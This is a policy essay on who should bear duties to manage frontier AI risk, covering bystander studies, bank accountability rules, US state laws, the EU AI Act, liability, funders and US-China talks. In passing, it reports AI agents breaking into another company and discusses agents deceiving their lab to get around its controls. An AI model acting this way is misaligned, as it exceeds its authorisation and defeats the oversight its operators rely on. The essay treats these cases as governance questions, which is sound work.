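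### Does naming someone work?

Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, staged thefts at Jones Beach in New York in the summer of 1972. A stranger left a radio on a beach blanket, and an accomplice took it. According to the psychologist Robert Cialdini's account in *Influence*, 19 of the 20 people who had agreed to watch the stranger's things tried to stop the thief, compared with 4 of the 20 whom the stranger hadn't asked. That difference is much larger than the usual bystander effect. The people who had agreed were also more likely to notice the theft. If a lab gives somebody the job of watching for a particular danger, that person may therefore be more likely to notice it as well as to respond to it.

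In *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, Austin (1979) staged similar thefts in front of students sitting alone in a college corridor. A preliminary test showed that a promise to watch was "absolutely necessary" for them to intervene, so in the main studies the victim first got each student to promise. Even then, students stepped in more often when the victim stood to lose a lot. When the loss was small, women helped much more often than men. So a promise matters a great deal, but not everyone who makes one will try equally hard to keep it.

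These bystanders had agreed to a request from the person who needed them minutes later, whereas the US government never agreed to the July letter. The experiments support getting a party to accept a duty more than they support announcing that it has one.

Britain has tried something similar with bankers. Its Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, gives each senior manager at a bank a written statement of what they are responsible for. If something goes wrong in that area, regulators can punish a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, surveyed firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and about 95% of them said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour.

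Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, pointed out that the 120 firms surveyed were less than 10% of those covered. A balanced sample of that size would still put the true figure within about four percentage points. The larger problem is that the firms were reporting on their own behavior to their regulator. In a separate study by the banks' trade association, described in Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, 60 senior managers at 25 institutions also reported more caution about risk. A trade association has less reason to praise a regulation, but these managers were still describing themselves.

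Neither study compared British banks with similar banks outside the regime, and other reforms, such as higher capital requirements, arrived in the same period. In its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the PRA wrote that the regime is "widely regarded" as having made firms safer, which is evidence of its reputation. It is reasonable to believe that bankers now know what they answer for, but much less certain that their banks are safer as a result.

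After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act. But companies did more to improve their reported profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, which are harder for an auditor to object to. The scandals had also made investors and auditors more suspicious, so the improvement can't all be due to certification.

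The first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company. Five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every charge. Signing the accounts makes it hard for executives to say they were somebody else's job, but they can still say they didn't know about the fraud. A duty on an AI executive should therefore include finding out the facts.

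### Blame without control

An organisation that has to name a responsible person will be tempted to choose someone expendable. Madeleine Clare Elish described a version of this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can likewise absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control.

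In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety operator in the driver's seat, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame. But federal investigators also found two problems that the operator could not have fixed. Uber's software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

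A lab could easily give an engineer an unfair duty by making them approve everything its AI agents do. If the agents take 10,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, the engineer has less than three seconds for each. A duty is fair only if its holder has the time, information and authority to carry it out, including the authority to stop the work. For most decisions about frontier models, the holder therefore has to be an executive.

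Naming a person also shouldn't relieve the organisation of responsibility. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them couldn't use their accounts. In 2023, regulators fined the bank's former chief information officer, who had real authority over the move, £81,620 for not making sure that the main supplier was ready. They also fined the bank £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

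People who expect to answer for a failure also protect themselves with paperwork. A manager who must show "reasonable steps" has good reason to record every step, whether or not it made anything safer. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* describes an ambition, shared by ministers and regulators, to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. Ministers and regulators evidently believe that much of the work adds little, though they have yet to show they can remove it without weakening the duty. Testing what the duty-holder can do would help. For example, an evaluator could send a lab a fake incident report at night and time how long someone with the power to stop a training run takes to respond.

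### Who acts if the named party doesn't

When everybody knows whose job something is, the others can leave it to that person. In Diekmann's unequal pairs of students, the obvious candidate usually acted, but the partner almost never did. At those rates, nobody would have acted in about 15% of pairs, the same as when the two players were equal, because the partner's inaction cancelled the gain from having an obvious candidate. The only improvement was that the two seldom duplicated each other's work.

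A *backup duty* gives the partner a reason to keep watching. Bauhn's passer-by at the pond can at first leave the rescue to the lifeguard, but must act if the lifeguard can't or won't, provided it doesn't require too great a sacrifice. Diekmann's obvious candidates acted 84% of the time. If the named party does the same, and a backup who sees it fail acts equally often, the chance that nobody acts falls from 16% to about 3%.

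That calculation assumes that whatever stopped the named party won't also stop the backup. Two competing labs would probably give way to the same pressure, so a lab's backup should be a different kind of organisation. The backup also has to learn of the failure in time. A duty to report an incident within 24 hours could require the lab to send the backup a confirmation, and the backup would step in if none had arrived by the 25th hour.

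The backup may complain that this is unfair. The philosopher Liam Murphy argued that people must do their own fair share but not other people's. Bauhn disagrees, holding that the duty to rescue is limited by how much the rescuer would have to sacrifice, not by the fairness of the share. Bauhn adds that those who refused to act remain to blame, both for failing the child and for leaving somebody else to make up for it. An agreement between organisations could require the party that failed to repay the backup's costs plus a penalty, so that leaving the job to the backup is never cheaper.

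Backups work best for tasks that another party can take over, such as issuing a warning or paying for research. But a rival can't repair a lab's containment or end its training run. If the lab won't do these things itself, the backup has to be someone who can stop the work from outside, such as a government or the company that rents the lab its computing power.

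## Duties for AI labs and those who fund them

A government can step in when a lab fails only if a rule already defines the lab's duties. Frontier labs now have duties under laws in California, New York and Illinois and under the European Union's AI Act. Six companies have also accepted voluntary duties in an accord with the White House. None of these rules limits how fast a lab may develop AI. They mostly require labs to write down how they will manage the danger, follow those plans, and report when things go wrong.

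| | Who must act | By when | Who checks | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
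| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act** (in stages from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | The same as in New York |
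| **EU AI Act** (since August 2025, with fines since August 2026) | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations | Report serious incidents without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **White House Accord** (September 2026) | Six named companies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards | Nothing specified |

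### Labs that write their own rules

In California, a large developer's main duty is to have a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it will test for catastrophic risks and what safeguards it will apply. *California SB 53* (2025), the law's text in AGORA, requires the developer to publish its framework and comply with it. A voluntary safety policy therefore becomes a legal duty once the developer adopts it as its framework. About every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally.

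The lab still chooses what to promise, so a vague framework is legally safer for it than a precise one. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about what OpenAI had meant and hardly addressed what a careful developer would have done. A lab can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Clauses that let a lab relax its safeguards when a rival does would probably be allowed too, since a lab that used one would still be following its own framework.

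From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The auditor must also assess whether the company has designated senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough power to do so. A company whose designated executive can't delay a release should fail that part of the audit.

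But the auditor checks whether the lab complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework. The auditor doesn't check whether the lab's models are safe. The lab also picks the auditor, and may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the lab's premises. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers have little auditing experience.

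According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), states let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's own.

### Would the July break-in have counted?

All three states define a critical safety incident narrowly and in nearly the same way. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone or stealing model weights, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that the laws treat as catastrophic. The break-in would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions, so the laws may not have required a lab to report the event that persuaded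 Amodei to call for a slowdown.

The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, requires developers who sign it to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

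The starting point of a deadline matters as much as its length. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company can keep investigating whether an event was critical before the deadline starts to run, much as governments can keep assessing an outbreak before they notify the World Health Organization. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A regulator could later use the company's messages to show when the company knew enough to form that belief.

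### A threshold that models can slip under

Legislators wanted a trigger that a developer could check before training began, so they based it on the number of calculations used in training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations. Such models aren't "frontier models" under the state laws, so developers don't have to publish a transparency report on them or report their incidents, though California encourages developers to report the incidents. A lab that has trained a larger model must still have a framework, but the framework has to cover only the larger models.

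The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover most of these models, but it will also cover more models that pose little danger. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definitions. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

One alternative is to measure what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan likes it as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the later stage, reinforcement learning, where labs teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could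 therefore stay under a loss limit by doing more of its training in that stage.

### What a fine is worth

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. A lab with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in that much about every 13 minutes, so the penalty is unlikely to change its plans. The EU could fine the same lab $1.2 billion. It can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the European market, which would usually hurt the lab more than the fine.

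Small fines can still matter because few companies want to tell customers and investors that a court found them in breach of a safety law. California also protects employees who report a violation. But these pressures work best on a company with a reputation for care, which the lab most likely to cause a disaster may not have.

### Naming people inside the company

The EU's code comes closest to solving the problem of many hands. One of its ten safety commitments is to allocate responsibility for the most serious risks at every level of the company, in four roles:

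- **Oversight** belongs to a part of the board, such as a risk committee.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who manage the risks from day to day, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run the company's main business.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the rest is working.

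Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes it harder to blame someone who lacked the power to prevent the harm. Separating ownership from monitoring matters because an executive whose bonus depends on a release date is badly placed to judge whether the model is ready. However, the code doesn't require companies to publish the names, and regulators can fine only the company, whereas British bank managers face greater personal consequences.

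### The White House Accord

Under the accord of 29 September 2026, companies are meant to adopt a similar structure, but no law requires them to. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to make sure the company fixes any problems found. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's company and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

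The original accord had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene its board committee.

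These promises are much better than those in the July letter, because anybody can check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. They are also easy to keep, because a company could meet every deadline before its auditor starts work. The companies have not committed to a date for finishing the audits or to publishing the findings, and each company sets its own minimum standards.

Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could therefore be in legal trouble, but one that openly missed the deadline probably wouldn't be. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

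### Did labs keep their earlier promises?

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden, and nine more joined later. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

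A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the company may have good security and say little about it. But the public can't tell whether a company that says little is keeping its promise, so Wang and colleagues wanted companies to disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. California's legislators agreed, writing in SB 53 that voluntary reporting had not been consistent or sufficient.

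A later assessment, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, was harsher. The institute had independent experts grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and none of the other five did better than a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, isn't neutral, and the grades reflect how good the companies' practices were as well as whether they matched earlier promises. Still, both studies show large differences between companies, so the labs can't fairly be praised or condemned as a group.

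Deadlines have made it easier to establish when AI companies fail to keep their commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft that February and said a final version would follow within three months. When it missed that deadline, critics noticed within days, but nobody penalised the company, which published the final version in August.

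Labs can also meet their goals early. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026. This is weaker evidence than an audit because Anthropic assessed itself, but the company had specified the comparison eight months before it knew the result.

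### Is liability enough?

Product liability, which Sacks prefers to an approval process, has advantages. A regulator has to know in advance which safeguards will work, whereas a company that must pay for harm has a reason to find out, and it knows its own models best. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepted that regulators often lack the information they need, and gave this as a reason why, until 2026, Anthropic had asked only for transparency laws.

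Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link too hard to prove, a court can presume it. The EU also regulates AI through the AI Act, so it doesn't rely on liability alone, although Constantin presents the change as Europe choosing Sacks's approach.

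The new rules leave large gaps. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, and damage to property or data they don't use solely for work. Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't have used them against OpenAI. Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and a lab whose model behaved in a wholly new way would raise this defence.

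American law relies more on showing fault. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state wins, other labs will know much better what a court expects of anyone who tests dangerous agents. But a ruling may take years, and labs release new models every few months.

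A larger problem than delay is that a lab can't pay for more damage than it is worth, which the legal scholar Steven Shavell called the *judgment-proof problem* in 1986. Suppose that $20 billion of extra safety work would cut a lab's chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The work would be worth $100 billion to the world, which is 1% of $10 trillion. But if the lab is worth $1 trillion, that is the most it can lose, so the work would be worth only $10 billion to its owners. A lab that cared only about its owners would refuse to spend the $20 billion, even if courts were certain to hold it liable for all the damage. If the catastrophe killed most people, there might also be nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

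In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make labs pay extra for small accidents that could have been catastrophic. For example, if an accident did $10 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the lab would owe another $1 billion. The lab would then be charged for the risk of a catastrophe while it could still pay. But no jury could estimate that chance with any confidence, and the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the harm. In this example they would be 100 times the harm, so the proposal would probably need legislation.

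### What Amodei wants in law

In a passage of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei asks for regulation "in addition to" existing product liability and says that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. This addresses one of Sacks's complaints, that an approval process would replace product liability. But Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which is a milder standard than Europe's.

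His proposals grew stricter during 2026. In June he based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration because aircraft, like AI models, are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. Outside experts would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

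By November, Amodei had added embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using new models to build their successors, and pacing. Risk assessments and audits give a government information, but the speed limit is the only one of these duties that would have slowed every lab without anyone having to prove that a particular model was dangerous. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because labs use their models for research internally.

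The embedded evaluators are supposed to solve that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams have. They would track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An evaluator with that access could see whether a new model had started work on its successor during the waiting period.

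Amodei's threshold needs more work. If his law required testing at 10^26 calculations, it would not cover most of the models his own company, Anthropic, released in 2026. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. That is hard to reconcile with the bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which would have overridden some state laws.

### Would another funder step in?

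Labs depend on investors and on suppliers of computing power, who can also set conditions. These investors and suppliers have their own version of the replacement excuse, that if one investor insists on safety, the lab will take money from a less demanding one.

Even when this is true, the investor still has some power. If a lab would lose $2 billion by moving its training to another supplier, it should accept any safety condition that costs it less than that rather than move. A funder's influence is limited by what it would cost to replace that funder, which varies enormously between kinds of funder.

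**Large investors and cloud partners** can ask for board seats, access to safety information and payment in stages. In October 2025, Microsoft negotiated a term requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had done so. Investors can evidently negotiate outside verification when their own money is at stake. They could ask for a similar panel to confirm that a model had passed its safety tests before releasing the next payment.

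Investors have also used their power against restraint. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no board seat, but it offered jobs to him and any staff who followed, and he was back at OpenAI within five days. Other investors have accepted much less power than their money might buy. Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no board seat, according to court documents that The New York Times reported in March 2025. Competition law is one reason for caution, since Google and Anthropic sell rival models.

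An investor with equal stakes in two labs gains nothing when one overtakes the other, and it loses if they cause a disaster together. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, it would therefore want both to slow down. But if it told both to do so, it might face an antitrust case. In 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. An investor would be safer asking each lab separately for audits and incident reports, which don't restrict what the lab can sell.

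In 2026 a lab can probably replace a cautious investor quite easily, given that Anthropic raised $81 billion from the public in November. Computing power is harder to replace. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, Parler was offline for about five weeks before a smaller company took it on. A frontier lab needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in a few places, and very few companies have that many to spare. A cloud company therefore has a much weaker excuse than a venture capitalist if it says the lab would just find a replacement. A cloud company could write into its contract that it will suspend a training run if the lab shuts out its evaluators.

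**Public shareholders** get information that private promises never guaranteed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how Anthropic first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November, it told them it had decided, based on the future models it expected, that the threshold was met. In the safety report on its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the safety report would have missed the more important one. Companies that mislead investors can face lawsuits and regulators, so they write prospectuses more carefully than essays.

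Shareholders can also vote. In 2021, a small fund called Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and still won three seats on its board, because much larger funds backed it. That can't happen at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed company of this kind can sue over that balance if they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a company worth $2 trillion, a $2 million stake is a millionth of the shares. But few of these lawsuits are likely to succeed, because the same law protects directors who make an informed and rational decision without a conflict of interest.

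The excuse that someone else would provide the money anyway is nearly correct for shareholders who only sell their shares. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that selling shares in harmful companies barely raises those companies' cost of capital, because other investors buy the shares. They concluded that investors who want change should keep their shares and use their votes.

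**Philanthropies** can attach conditions that a profit-seeking investor would not want. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of the foundation's leaders, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. What this achieved is unclear. A board seat gives a donor the most influence while the lab still needs the donor, and OpenAI soon needed billions, which foundations couldn't supply. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

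OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept a stronger power when the company restructured in 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt the release of a model. The committee's members therefore can't say they are unable to act, and the lab can't replace them as it can an investor.

Most foundations would do more good by paying for work that labs neglect, such as developing methods to verify a pause. They could also pay evaluators, which would partly answer Karpf's question about who pays them, though a donor who owns shares in a lab would bring back the conflict of interest. If a foundation stops funding this work, nobody else may step in. The FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million, some of it to AI safety, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. Other foundations offered emergency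 grants to some of the stranded projects, but these replaced only part of the funding, and somebody had to take responsibility for organising them. A foundation that plans to stop funding an evaluator could give a year's notice and help find another funder.

**Insurers** can charge careless companies more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. Several large American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. If insurers all fear the same catastrophe, a lab refused by one will struggle to find another, because none of them can afford to cover it. But the lab can operate without insurance unless a law or a contract requires it.

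Insurers don't always make their customers safer. Josephine Wolff argued in *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) that insurers had done little to improve companies' computer security, partly because they had poor data on which precautions worked. Insurers know even less about which precautions work for frontier AI.

Nuclear power offers a better model. American reactor operators must each buy about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them must contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion, so each can lose money because of another's carelessness. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their insurer uses the institute's ratings when it sets premiums, so a careless operator pays more even before it has an accident. The government caps what nuclear operators owe, and a similar pool for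 frontier labs would be far too small to cover the worst catastrophes. But it would give Anthropic and Google a direct financial reason to ask how OpenAI tests its agents.

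## Duties for states

Most frontier labs are in the United States or China, so those two governments could slow AI development far more than any others. The presidents of both countries have discussed limits on AI, but neither government has accepted a duty to slow its own companies.

### Why each government distrusts a slowdown

The Trump administration treats falling behind China as a greater danger than AI itself. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, Axios reported, he said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

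We can model this argument as an assurance game, in which each side prefers to slow down if the other does. In the version with two labs, a lab that slowed while its rival raced got 0, and slowing made sense if the lab was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would slow too. Bessent thinks a country that slowed while its rival raced would suffer a disaster. If we change the 0 to −17 and keep the other payoffs the same, a government should slow only if it is more than 95% sure that the other will. So his argument is a good reason to demand excellent verification, but it doesn't rule out a joint pause. Inspectors who catch cheating within days would also make the disaster less likely, because the government that had paused could restart its labs before it fell far behind.

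Bessent predicts that China won't pause. The United States could test that prediction by publicly offering China a pause that both sides can verify.

China has its own reasons for suspicion, since a plan to slow AI while keeping America ahead would require China to stay behind. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also warned that everyone, not only Americans, would be in serious danger if China took the lead. Beijing called the American campaign "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", as Benedict Collins reported for TechRadar. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Guo's complaint was about the campaign's motives, so it leaves open whether China would slow down if the United States did.

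### What Trump and Xi agreed

By mid-September, Bessent was willing to discuss "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same source reports that Bessent described a new dialogue between the two governments in a speech on 10 November. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

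Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. If that agreement holds, it goes well beyond what Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included it, and nobody can hold China to a promise that only the American side has described.

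The incident channel is the most useful of these agreements because it has a specific task. If AI agents from a Chinese lab broke into American companies, or the reverse, a quick warning could limit the damage and stop the victim's government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the channel only works if both governments answer it. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

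To make using the channel a duty, each government would have to name the office that calls and the office that answers, and the two governments would have to agree on which incidents count and how many hours each side has to act. Both will be reluctant to report incidents that reveal what their labs can do. They could start with incidents that have already reached the other country, since the victims there may well find out anyway.

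### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bessent took part, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The list of signatories has since changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management,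 and the Dutch copy adds verification.

The signatories accepted responsibility "for all actors in the AI ecosystem, based on their role". The two most definite commitments came from developers, who agreed to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and from policymakers, who agreed to offer employees secure channels for reporting serious risks without retaliation. Each company or government can meet its commitment without the others, and a journalist could ask each signatory whether it has done so.

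Most of the other promises are looser. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognised the value of better arrangements for sharing information about incidents and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". None of the commitments has a deadline or a penalty, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

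### A global framework within a year

On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

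Guterres made his request to 193 countries, so no single country will be responsible if there is no framework in November 2027. He won't be in office to object, because he leaves at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The deadline is also very short for the UN. Governments took four years to adopt the pandemic treaty that leaders had called for in 2021.

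A third appeal, started by the Finnish and Norwegian governments, came before these two. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It called on companies to accept mandatory testing, governments to coordinate standards, and UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold.

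| Appeal | Who should act | By when | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call for Control** (September) | Companies, governments and UN members in general | No date | Nothing specified |
| **Paris Call** (9 November) | The countries and companies that signed, according to their roles | No date | Nothing specified |
| **Guterres's request** (23 November) | All UN member states | Within a year | Nothing specified |

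None of these names a full duty-holder, meaning a party that must do a specific thing by a set time and is held accountable if it doesn't. The Paris Call comes closest, because its signatories made promises about their own conduct. Adding dates to the promises about shutdown and whistleblowers would have been easy.

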